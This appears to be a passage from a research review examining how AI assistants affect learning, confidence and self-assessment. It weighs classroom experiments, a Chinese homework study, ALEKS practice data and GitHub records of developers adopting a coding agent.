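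Contractor and Reyes convert the 17 percent loss to 0.19 standard deviations. Their figures imply a drop of only about 5 marks out of 100, from an average of about 31 for students without AI to 26 for those who had used plain GPT-4. Students more than doubled their practice grades with GPT Tutor but did no better in the exam than classmates who had only a textbook.

Unlike the plain chatbot, GPT Tutor withheld answers and drew on teachers' guidance about the problems. The experiment cannot show which of these differences prevented the loss. It also provides little evidence about unfamiliar material, because the sessions reviewed topics students had already covered in class.

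### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes built their model of tutoring and delegation to explain an experiment on material that was new to the participants. In spring 2025 they recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, and randomly assigned each of them one of three topics: blockchain (the technology behind cryptocurrencies), carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. On average, students rated their knowledge of their topic at 1.5 out of 10 and correctly answered about 30 percent of the questions on a short initial test.

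Everyone then had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. They all had an introductory text and could search the web. Half could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open on their computer. About 70 percent of this group used it. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a five-question test without help. About a week later they returned for a ten-question test and a second essay on the same topic, again without help. Contractor and Reyes had not told them to expect either.

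| Measure | Without AI access | Gain from AI access | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 |
| First essay, AI available (out of 10) | 5.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Second essay, no AI (out of 10) | 4.47 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

These figures compare all students who were allowed to use AI with all those who were not. About 30 percent of the first group did not use it, so the gain for students who did was probably larger, around 0.41 standard deviations on the first test.

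The gain a week later matters more for skill acquisition but is less certain. Its p-value is 0.068, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent. The data are consistent with anything from no gain to a gain of about 8 percentage points. The second essay supports the test result (p = 0.083), but the same students produced both, so it is not independent confirmation.

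Cheating also makes the first gain less certain. In the exit survey, 1 percent of students without AI access admitted looking up answers during the same-day test, and the rate was about 10 percentage points higher among those with access. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 17 to 22 percent of the gain. When they drop everyone who admitted it, the effect falls from 0.28 to 0.15, though this may overcorrect because it removes more students from the AI group. Neither proctors nor students reported any cheating in the second session, so the smaller gain a week later is more trustworthy in this respect.

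### Why the undergraduates learned more

AI access did not change how long students worked, but it changed how they divided their time. Students without AI spent 53 percent of their time writing. For students with AI, the share spent writing was 5.3 percentage points lower, and the share spent reading and searching was 4.4 points higher.

Students worked for about 34 minutes, so this shift gave those with AI access only a minute and a half more reading. At the rate the other students learned, that time was worth about one point on the test, but the gain was seven points. Unless reading teaches far more per minute than writing does, most of the gain must have come from something else. ChatGPT's explanations are the obvious candidate, since more than half of the students with access asked it to explain a concept, while 29 percent asked it to draft text.

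A research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted the students by how they used it. The table compares each group, in standard deviations, with all the students who had no AI access.

| Use of AI | Students | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback only | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both explanations and delegation | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
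| Delegation only | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who only delegated handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later their advantage was gone. This is what the model predicts, but the group had only seven students. The margin of error on their later test score is almost 0.8 standard deviations, so they could have learned much less than students without AI or somewhat more. The group's size is also disputable, because when Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in this group.

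The 20 students in the middle row had AI write some of their essay and still learned, as far as one can tell, at least as much as those who only asked for explanations. Perhaps delegation does little harm to someone who also tries to understand the topic. But the students chose how to use AI, and these 20 had scored higher on the initial test than the explanation-only group (37 percent against 27). Contractor and Reyes could adjust for that difference, but not for differences they did not measure, such as how fast someone learns.

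The students also had unusually good reasons to learn. They earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes for each correct test answer and each point on the essay. Someone with an essay due at midnight and no test afterward has less reason to ask for explanations.

Using AI seems to have made students more realistic about its benefits. Students without access thought it would have raised their score on the later test by about 25 percentage points. Those with access estimated a gain of 3 points, close to the measured 3.9. In the BCG experiment, by contrast, consultants who used ChatGPT became too confident in it. The students had just taken a test without AI, which may have shown them how little they had retained.

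### Other experiments with students

Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other randomized experiments in which students studied with or without AI and then took a test alone. On average, studying with AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That would put the average student who studied with AI ahead of about 58 percent of those who studied without it.

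The interval is for the average effect across experiments, so it is a poor guide to the effect in any one classroom. Individual results ranged from the loss of 0.19 with plain GPT-4 in Turkey to a gain of 0.86 among engineering students who followed a structured set of prompts. Some of the 14 experiments tested plain chatbots and others tested specially designed tutors, and they ranged from sessions of less than an hour to courses of several weeks.

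The true average may be lower. Some of the biggest gains, of 0.40, 0.52 and 0.67, come from experiments in medical and dental schools with between 70 and 187 students. The largest experiment, with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, found a gain of 0.26, and one with 572 students learning Esperanto in Nottingham found no clear effect in either direction. One would expect this pattern if small experiments with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. Fan cites a review of AI in mathematics education that found substantial signs of such publication bias, and another review, of 56 studies, in which only 21 percent had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

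The choice of experiments also matters. Contractor and Reyes left out working professionals and people recruited online from the general public, which excludes the losses found by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, as well as the small gain in Argentina. The 14 experiments also don't include one by Barcaui (2025), described by Fan, in which 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Few experiments have waited that long to test people.

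In a broader Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues started with 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that met their standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the others, such as surveys and descriptions of classroom practice, did not try to test it. But of the 868 papers they screened for the latest update, 201 reported an experiment or something close to one, and only 32 of those were included.

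Walker and colleagues conclude that students seem to benefit more from AI that explains unfamiliar material than from AI that does their work for them, though neither reliably helps them learn. Contractor and Reyes interpret their results the same way, but the two conclusions are not independent, because the 52 include their experiment as well as the Turkish one. Walker and colleagues' conclusions are less favorable than the pooled estimate. They list several experiments in which AI tutors and hint systems did no better than static materials or ordinary practice software, and they found no evidence yet of gains that last beyond about a week.

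The Stanford review also reports that Contractor and Reyes found no improvement in the overall quality of the second essay, whereas the October 2026 version of their paper gives a gain of 0.24. The review covers papers published up to June, so the estimate seems to have changed between versions, which makes it a weak basis for claims about lasting improvement in writing.

### Steering students towards explanations

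If asking AI for explanations protects learning, getting students to do it should improve their learning. Testing this directly is better than comparing students who chose different uses. Contractor and Reyes found six randomized experiments that each gave all students the same AI and steered some towards using it as a tutor.

In four of the six experiments, the intervention raised later scores compared with unsteered AI. GPT Tutor in Turkey raised them by 0.18 standard deviations, and written advice on how to use AI raised them by 0.22 in an experiment by Gallegos. Requiring secondary school students to take notes while using AI for reading raised them by about 0.13. The structured prompts for engineering students raised them by 0.78, but that experiment had only 95 students across three groups. In the other two, a tutoring program for Java programmers and written advice for the Esperanto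 learners made no clear difference to test scores.

Students can do better than those using unsteered AI without doing better than those using no AI. Four of the six experiments also had a group without AI, and Contractor and Reyes give the figures needed for both comparisons.

| Material | Unsteered AI against no AI | Steered AI against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Engineering | +0.09 | +0.86 |
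| Java | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Esperanto | +0.04 | −0.12 |

Only the engineering students clearly learned more with steered AI than they would have without any AI. In Turkey, steering cancelled a loss in learning. In the other two experiments there was no clear loss, and steering added nothing. The evidence that seeking explanations protects learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps people learn more than they would from a textbook and practice.

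Fan suggests that one reason for the mixed results is that researchers can assign a tool but can't control how students think while using it. A student can click through hints without reading them, and another can take a finished answer and work out why it is right. Advice led the Esperanto learners who received it to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but they still learned no more.

Withholding too much help can also hinder learning, as the assistance dilemma suggests. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American college students received feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement and hints before the answer. Students who got hints first reported more mental effort and felt more independent, but they scored lower on the test that followed.

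This result may be consistent with the Turkish one if attempting a task first protects learning. Feedback normally follows an attempt, so Cao and colleagues' students had probably tried each task before they saw the answer, while the Turkish students could ask for the solution straight away. But another experiment in the Stanford review tested this explanation more directly, by making students attempt a task before they could use AI, and found no clear benefit.

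American middle school students using a mathematics program with an AI tutor only improved on the material they had practised when the program applied a stricter rule. The tutor could help them, but they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A later test showed no clear overall gain.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Most students use AI at home, without guidance. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. Almost none used generative AI at the start, and about 80 percent did by June 2025. Because students began at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each student's results after they began using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it.

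Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and they finished assignments in 45 minutes, down from 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. The decline took longer to appear in entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 percent lower on the high school exam and 18 percent lower on the college exam.

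Nearly all of the loss came from students who appeared to be having AI do their homework. About 81 percent of AI users finished it in much less time than even the fastest students without AI, and still got high marks. The other AI users took as long as non-users. Their homework scores suggest they were using AI too, but they did about as well in exams as students who never used it.

The study was not a randomized experiment, so selection could bias the results in two ways. First, students who lose interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that exam scores hardly ever fall by 20 percent in six months among students who do not use AI, even in the early period, when few had access to it and some must have lost interest. That is a good answer to this concern. Second, AI users who spent longer on homework may differ from those who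 finished faster. The two groups had similar earlier grades, but students who keep working for an hour when they could finish in half the time are probably more conscientious in other ways.

The size of the loss is harder to believe than its direction. The Chinese loss was 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put the average AI user below about 92 percent of non-users if scores follow a bell curve. The Turkish loss was 0.19. Strömberg and colleagues describe the two as similar because they compare percentages of the average score, 20 and 17, which don't account for how widely scores spread. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese study averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread. For a single subject, the loss is about half as large, but still more than three times the Turkish one. Months of skipped homework in China could well do more damage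 than four practice sessions in Turkey. Still, it would be better to see a loss this large replicated in a second county before relying on the figure.

Records from ALEKS, an American program for practising mathematics, support the idea that students save time at the expense of learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell by 27 percent among college students, 31 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students, and did not detectably change in grade 5. Students also got worse at word problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests, according to Walker and colleagues.

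The ALEKS comparison does not depend on who chose to use AI, so it avoids the main weakness of the Chinese study. It has a different one, which is that the records do not show whether anyone used AI at all. (Some of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS.)

### Study time and the alternative to AI

The Middlebury and Chinese results seem opposite partly because Contractor and Reyes kept study time almost constant. Their students had 35 minutes and little else to do in the room, and most used the full time. The experiment therefore measured how much people learn from a given amount of study time. In China, students could stop as soon as they finished the homework.

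A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Students without AI at Middlebury gained about 26 percentage points between the initial test and the one on the same day, and AI access added 7.2, so students with access learned about 28 percent more in the same time. Suppose they had also cut their study time by 30 percent, as the Chinese students did, and that learning is proportional to time. They would then have learned

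1.28 × 0.70 ≈ 0.90

times as much as students without AI, or 10 percent less. To come out even, they would have had to learn 43 percent more per minute. The two groups of students are very different and the proportion is only an assumption, but AI could plausibly make an hour of study more productive and still leave people knowing less.

Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what they do with the time they save. Someone who learns 10 percent less about gene editing but uses the spare ten minutes to start learning about carbon capture ends up knowing something about more topics. The Chinese students' exam results suggest that they did not spend the time on their other subjects, since their scores fell in every subject, by between 9 percent in Chinese and an average of 27 percent in the social sciences.

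The size of the effect also depends on what AI is compared with. At Middlebury, the alternative was a search engine, Wikipedia and a short text. Strömberg and colleagues mention an experiment at Harvard in which first-year physics students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a well-run class. A well-run class is a harder comparison, so the result is stronger evidence for the tutor. In other experiments, both groups have AI. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, where students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam when an algorithm chose the order of their practice problems. Everyone had the same AI tutor, so the gain shows the value of a well-chosen order, but the experiment did not test whether the tutor itself helped.

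Someone deciding whether to take on an unfamiliar subject outside school may not learn it at all without AI. None of the experiments described here compares AI users with people who didn't study the subject, because the researchers or the school decided what everyone would study. A learner who retains half as much from a chatbot as from a good course still gains something if they would never have signed up for the course.

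## Studies of confidence, motivation and self-knowledge

Someone who could learn a new subject with AI may never start if they doubt they can do it. AI could make people more confident of succeeding with an assistant, of succeeding alone, or both, but most studies of self-efficacy do not measure the two separately.

### Confidence with the assistant at hand

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 453 professionals did two writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT between the tasks and could use it on the second. After each task, all participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had enjoyed it and how skilled or effective they had felt.

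ChatGPT raised enjoyment by 0.47 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.65). It raised self-efficacy by only 0.19 standard deviations (−0.01 to 0.39), so that increase could be due to chance. A real increase would be a little surprising, because people contributed so little. Almost everyone who used ChatGPT submitted its text with light editing or none, and the editing did not improve their grades. They felt effective at producing a document with ChatGPT, but they may not have expected to write any better without it. Most had also done similar tasks before, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar problems.

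Two months after the experiment, 42 percent of those who had been given ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27 percent of the others. Noy and Zhang attribute the gap to knowledge of the tool and experience with it. People may therefore start using AI for more things without feeling any more capable.

*Detective scaffolding for within-session reasoning development* (2026) describes an engineering outreach session in which participants used AI tools and became more confident about an unfamiliar field. Ten participants rated their comfort with data and patterns, and the average rose from 3.5 to 4.6. But they had volunteered because they already liked engineering, and a lively session without AI might have had the same effect. Seven of the ten teams also said the AI tools made the work easy, so their success may only have made them more confident about using the tools.

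*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined which kind of help builds confidence. Korean undergraduates wrote two argumentative essays with ChatGPT's help on ideas, the text, both or neither, and rated their writing self-efficacy from 0 to 100 after each essay. The pilot had only 13 students left after exclusions, and two of the groups had just two students each.

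Students with full help averaged 82 for self-efficacy and those with none averaged 62. One student in the second group, who was used to writing with AI, accounted for much of the difference, and the confidence interval runs from a moderate loss to a very large gain. The questions were also about the essay the student had just written, such as whether they had been able to use evidence effectively, and a student could truthfully say yes even if ChatGPT had written most of it. Song and colleagues suggest that full help may build confidence in writing with AI but not in writing independently.

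All five students who had help only with the text became less confident between the first essay and the second, by an average of 5.7 points. Song and colleagues propose that the students may have felt worse about their own drafts after comparing them with ChatGPT's polished versions. However, the students may also have been tired by the end of a 100-minute session.

Song and colleagues add that students in the AI groups reported anxiety and uncertainty when help was reduced. They did not measure this anxiety, and each group seems to have had the same kind of help for both essays, so it is unclear what reduction they mean. These reports are at most weak evidence of learned dependence.

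### Doubt as a reason to rely on AI

Low self-efficacy could cause reliance on AI instead of resulting from it. Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025) worked with lecturers at a vocational institute in Singapore to build a chatbot for exam revision. Their paper, *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, describes "self-efficacy-driven dependency on AI" and a widening gap between stronger and weaker students. The lecturers said that students became more confident with the course content, but exam results did not significantly improve.

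Students who doubt themselves will probably rely more on a chatbot. Suppose it raises any student's chance of solving a problem to 0.8. A student who thinks she has a 0.2 chance alone expects to gain 0.6 by asking, while one who thinks she has a 0.6 chance expects to gain only 0.2. The first student will ask more often even if the chatbot doesn't change her confidence. Her dependence would reinforce itself only if asking also kept her from discovering that she can solve problems alone. To test this, researchers would need to measure self-efficacy before students get the chatbot and again after they lose it.

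### Boredom on returning to solo work

A person may feel able to do a task and still not want to do it. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in four experiments with more than 3,500 participants, who did everyday office tasks such as writing a performance review or a Facebook post. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT on the first task and then did the second without it.

The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* reports that when people moved from a task with AI to a different one without it, their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent. Both stayed about the same in people who had worked without AI throughout. The fall in motivation is modest, equivalent to a rating dropping from 5 to about 4.5.

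The researchers' explanation is that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most interesting, and leaves people feeling less in control. But people became bored when they began working alone, which was also when they regained their sense of control. The contrast between the two tasks seems a better explanation. Noy and Zhang's participants found writing more enjoyable with ChatGPT, and an ordinary task may seem dull after a pleasant, easy one.

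Boredom might help explain why Liu and colleagues' participants skipped more problems after losing their assistant. Yu and colleagues found no clear sign that using AI made people expect working alone to take more mental effort, but a task can become more boring without seeming any harder. Wu and colleagues' results do not show whether bored people give up sooner. The researchers also chose the second task, whereas someone who picks an unfamiliar project out of curiosity may be less easily bored by it.

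Studies of students often find more positive effects on motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites an eight-week study of Chinese university students learning languages, in which Duolingo and related AI tools increased motivation, partly by strengthening self-efficacy. Both this finding and Wu and colleagues' results could hold if AI makes work more attractive while it is available and solo work less attractive afterwards. It may also matter whether help comes from AI or a person. *From humans to AI* cites research in which people who did creative work with AI did not become significantly more confident in their creativity, unlike people who worked with other humans.

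### Help that nobody asked for

AI assistants increasingly offer help before anyone asks. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. The imagined help came from either a colleague or ChatGPT, and was either requested or unprompted. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Higher scores in the table mean participants felt more threatened.

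| | Help from a colleague | Help from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 1.83 | 2.37 |
| Not requested | 2.83 | 2.70 |

Workers found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from a colleague or ChatGPT, but for ChatGPT the difference was only 0.33 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also found ChatGPT's help more threatening than a colleague's, even when they had asked for it. In a second experiment, with 571 workers and an imaginary AI tool in PowerPoint, unrequested help was again more threatening. Whether the tool asked permission first or simply produced a draft made no clear difference.

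People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the tool again. Harari and Amir measured only what people said they would do in an imagined situation, and did not ask about taking on new work. They argue that help threatens people most on tasks that matter to their identity. If so, AI help might threaten people least on unfamiliar problems, though nobody seems to have tested this. Our Python programmer, for example, may resent an agent that rewrites her Python without being asked, but she has no reputation in Rust to defend.

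### Confidence in AI and confidence in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that separately measured kinds of confidence that other studies usually combine. The 319 participants, who all used generative AI at work at least once a week, described 936 tasks they had done with it. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. They also said whether they had thought critically during each task, and for about 60 percent of tasks they said they had.

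The researchers estimated how each rating was related to the odds of critical thinking, meaning the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it did not. They report each relationship as the change in the logarithm of the odds for each extra point of confidence. For example, a change of −0.69 means multiplying the odds by e^(−0.69) ≈ 0.50. The last column shows how each change would affect a task that started with a 60 percent chance of critical thinking.

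| One more point of confidence in | Change in log odds | Odds multiplied by | 60 percent becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| One's own ability without AI | +0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | +0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |

If someone becomes one point more confident both in AI and in themselves, the result is about 49 percent, so on these figures trusting AI has a larger effect than trusting oneself. People who take on an unfamiliar problem with AI are in an even worse position, because they may have high confidence in AI and little in themselves, the combination associated with the least critical thinking. Some of those surveyed said they could not tell whether an answer was right because they did not know the subject, and a few accepted the AI's work by default because they doubted their own.

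However, these are correlations in what people reported about themselves. The AI may also have deserved the confidence. Some people said they had not thought critically because the task was trivial, and it would be a waste of time to scrutinise a reliable tool's summary of an unimportant meeting. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the work contained errors, so their survey shows where over-reliance could occur, not how often it did. (Most of them work for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants.)

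*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system's advice and did worse than people who judged themselves accurately. The link between overestimation and poor performance is partly built into the measure, because people with low scores have more room to overestimate them. Still, the two studies together suggest that self-confidence helps people when it leads them to check AI's work but harms them when it leads them to reject good advice.

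### How well people judge their own performance

When people work with AI, they can easily mistake the quality of the result for their own ability, or fail to notice faults in the result. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used AI on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a benchmark for people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves the most, but with AI this pattern weakened or disappeared, so good performance was no longer a sign that someone judged themselves well.

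One reason may be that people hand over the checking along with the work. Yan and colleagues cite a randomized study in which undergraduates who wrote essays with AI relied on it to compare their drafts with the marking criteria. Writers normally learn how good they are partly by making such comparisons themselves. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in self-awareness and accuracy of judgment among people who routinely hand work to AI, although its focus on negative effects makes it more likely to find them.

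*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general loss of self-knowledge. In this experiment, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without it. Every group underestimated its score, and the size of the underestimate did not differ significantly between those who had practised with AI and those who had not. So AI did not make people overestimate what they could do alone. The result also counts against Liu and colleagues' suggestion that AI help makes people underrate themselves, at least after a short session on familiar material.

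The LSAT and fractions results can both be right, because the LSAT result concerns work done with AI and the fractions result concerns ability without it. Someone could overestimate the quality of their assisted work and underestimate their unassisted ability. That person would keep using AI to take on problems and avoid trying them alone, as the dependence hypothesis predicts. But the difference between the results may have nothing to do with AI, since people often overrate themselves on hard tests and underrate themselves on easy ones.

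Maier and colleagues also tested whether better self-knowledge changes how people use AI. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on what they understood. This roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer. It also multiplied their odds of success on the unaided test by 1.51, which would raise a 60 percent success rate to about 69 percent. Giving people more points for using less help made no clear difference to either outcome.

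People may need such a message because they misjudge their own AI use. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with short tasks, people predicted that they would use AI for 33 percent of the tasks but used it for 47 percent. However, Maier and colleagues' message contained a warning as well as information, so some people may have cut back because they took it as an instruction, without understanding their own abilities any better.

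### A survey of two dozen people

The effects of months of AI use on self-assessment are harder to study. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. They report that the share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent, and that 39 percent eventually followed the same routine of thinking first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT. They also report that on the most complex of four mathematical problems, people's belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

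The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so the 39 percent in the last one is nine people, up from three in the first. Because some people left between surveys and others joined, the changes may partly reflect who answered.

The gap between belief and accuracy may also compare different people, because people rated their answer to a problem only if they had used ChatGPT on it, while the accuracy figure seems to include everyone. The accuracy figures for the four problems, 95.2, 81.0, 66.7 and 47.8 percent, cannot all come from the same number of respondents, since the first three fit a group of 21 and the last fits a group of 23.

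Hümmer and colleagues conclude from a survey that the difficult part of solving problems with AI is now checking the solution rather than producing it. This is plausible and agrees with the BCG and IG experiments, but the survey adds little support because it had no group working without AI, and people also make more mistakes on harder mathematics when they work alone.

### Confidence that hides the difficulty

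Confidence encourages people to start a project, but they may be wrong about how hard it will be. Suppose our programmer has finished her first Rust tool with the agent. She had estimated her chance of success at 0.7 and the burden in time and frustration at 25, and the project went well. She now plans a Rust server that many people will use at once, and assumes the same figures. If she values success at 100, her expected benefit is 70, which exceeds the burden of 25. But if her real chance is 0.4 and the real burden is 50, her expected benefit is only 40, and she would do better not to start.

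Her mistake is easy to make because the agent handled most of the difficulties in the first project, and she may not have noticed them. Someone who had written the tool by hand would know which parts took a week. People have particular trouble judging how hard an unfamiliar problem is because they do not know what usually goes wrong, and a smooth first success with AI gives them little chance to find out.

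Overconfidence does more harm the longer an error stays hidden. If the server fails to compile on the first day, she can drop the project after using perhaps 5 of the 50, and a few false starts of that kind may be worth it for the projects that work. If the program runs but leaks its users' data, she may not find out until after she has released it.

Too little confidence is also a problem. If the programmer underrates her unaided ability, as Maier and colleagues' participants did, she may leave a Python bug unfixed or give it to the agent, and she will not discover that she could have fixed it herself.

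### From confidence to choice

Few studies connect the self-efficacy they measure with the tasks people later choose, partly because researchers usually assign the tasks, measure confidence at the end and don't follow up. Noy and Zhang contacted their participants again, but asked whether they were using ChatGPT at work, not whether they had taken on any work that was new to them. Surveys such as Lee and colleagues' cover tasks people have already done, so they miss those that people considered and turned down.

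Another reason is that the effect may be too small to detect. Suppose that AI raises self-efficacy by 0.19 standard deviations, as Noy and Zhang estimated, and that each standard deviation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to choose an unfamiliar task. The second figure is a guess. The extra confidence would then raise the share who choose it by

0.19 × 10 = 1.9 percentage points.

An experiment would need about 11,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 50 to 51.9 percent. AI also makes many tasks quicker and easier, which could change people's choices much more than a slight rise in confidence does. Researchers would have to separate these effects, for example by asking people how likely they are to succeed at a specific task with and without AI, then letting them choose whether to attempt it under each condition.

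## Records of people coding outside their usual range

Many programmers store their work on GitHub, a website for sharing software projects that records each saved set of changes, called a commit, with its date and the files changed. Researchers can use these records to follow what people choose to work on over months or years, whereas in most of the experiments the researchers chose the tasks. Programmers work in more languages and try more unfamiliar components after taking up AI tools, but because they also choose when to use AI, it is hard to tell how much of this the tools cause. None of the records includes a test of what people can do without AI.

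### New languages after adopting an agent

Quispe and Xu tested their model of delegation on 5,346 developers who began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between April 2025 and January 2026. Claude Code adds a line to its commits naming Claude as co-author, so a developer's first such commit gives an approximate date of adoption. GitHub does not record the language of a commit, so Quispe and Xu inferred it from the names of the 57 million files that these and other sampled developers changed over 28 months, counting a file ending in ".rs", for example, as Rust.

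The study compared 2,813 developers who adopted the agent by September 2025 with 2,533 who adopted it later, using only the months before the later group had started. Suppose early adopters went from 1 programming language to 4 between April and June, while later adopters went from 1 to 1.5. The estimated rise from adopting the agent would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 languages. Because both groups eventually chose the same agent, they are probably more alike than users and non-users would be. Everyone in the sample made at least five commits with Claude, so the results do not cover people who tried it once and stopped.

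| Monthly outcome | Average before adoption | Change in adoption month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages used | 0.90 | +2.53 | +1.23 | +0.69 |
| Languages new to the developer | 0.31 | +1.19 | +0.13 | about 0 |
| Commits | 10.7 | +35.1 | +21.0 | +12.1 |

The number of new languages soon fell back, as the model predicts. The number of languages in use also fell back, and after about four months the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Some developers may have used a new language for one project and then stopped using it.

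### More languages or more coding

The starting average of 0.90 languages is low because Quispe and Xu counted months without any public coding as zero. In months when early adopters did code publicly, they already used 2.9 languages on average, so they were coding publicly in about 31 percent of months (0.90 ÷ 2.9). The adoption month always includes some coding, because it is defined by a commit. If every developer had coded as they did in an ordinary active month, the average would have risen from 0.90 to 2.9, which is most of the reported increase.

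The table below extends this rough calculation to the other measures. The last column adds the estimated rise to the earlier average. "Spread" measures how evenly a developer divides their work among languages. It is 0 for one language and 0.69 for an even split between two.

| Measure | All months before adoption | Months with coding before adoption | Adoption month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages used | 0.90 | 2.9 | about 3.4 |
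| New languages | 0.31 | about 1.0 | about 1.5 |
| Spread | 0.15 | about 0.48 | about 0.53 |

By this comparison, the adoption month was only somewhat more varied than an ordinary month of coding. The comparison slightly understates the increase in new languages, because every language counted as new when the records began in January 2024. An ordinary month of coding in mid-2025 would probably have brought fewer than one new language.

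The agent may well have caused the extra coding, but coding more often is different from moving into unfamiliar languages. Quispe and Xu acknowledge that after the first month the increase came from a larger volume of work, and that individual commits did not become more varied. They also ran the analysis with false adoption dates, a year before the real ones, and found no jump. However, developers need not have coded in the false month, so this check cannot rule out the problem. A better check would use an earlier month in which each developer had made a commit.

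The results are more convincing for regular coders, whose habits were already well documented. Among 1,425 developers who had coded in at least half of the months before adoption, the number of new languages rose by 0.68 in the adoption month, or about two extra languages for every three developers. That increase is a little over half of the headline figure, but still noticeable.

### Shipping code in a language and knowing it

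To check whether the increase came entirely from code that the agent wrote, Quispe and Xu removed every commit that named Claude as co-author. The number of languages still rose by 1.66 in the adoption month, about two-thirds of the original 2.53, and the number of new languages rose by 0.72 instead of 1.19.

The result is therefore not just a count of the agent's output. But developers also made about 18 more commits without Claude's name that month, so extra coding could explain much of this rise too. Some of those commits may contain AI-written code, since people can remove the co-author line and many other AI tools leave no trace. Even a commit that a developer typed herself may show little knowledge of the language, because a programmer who corrects a few lines of the agent's Rust counts as having used Rust in her own work.

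Quispe and Xu do not claim that developers learned the languages, and Shen and Tamkin found in an experiment that people can finish a task with AI but learn less from it.

### Which came first, the project or the agent

Selection is the most serious problem with concluding that the agent caused the change, since a developer may install Claude Code because she has already decided to use a new language. Comparing her with later adopters does not solve this, because they may not have been starting a project in a new language that month.

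Developers were already using 0.37 more languages in the month before their first commit with Claude. Quispe and Xu think the main reason is that people try the agent privately before it appears in a public commit, but they accept that the rise could also come from people preparing for a new project. They describe their results as associations and say that a causal test would need access to the agent to change for reasons unrelated to anyone's projects, for example because a free version reached some regions first.

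An agent can affect a programmer's decisions before she installs it. If our programmer chose Rust because she had heard that agents write it well, the agent widened the range of work she was willing to attempt. The estimate is too high only to the extent that people would have used the new languages without the agent.

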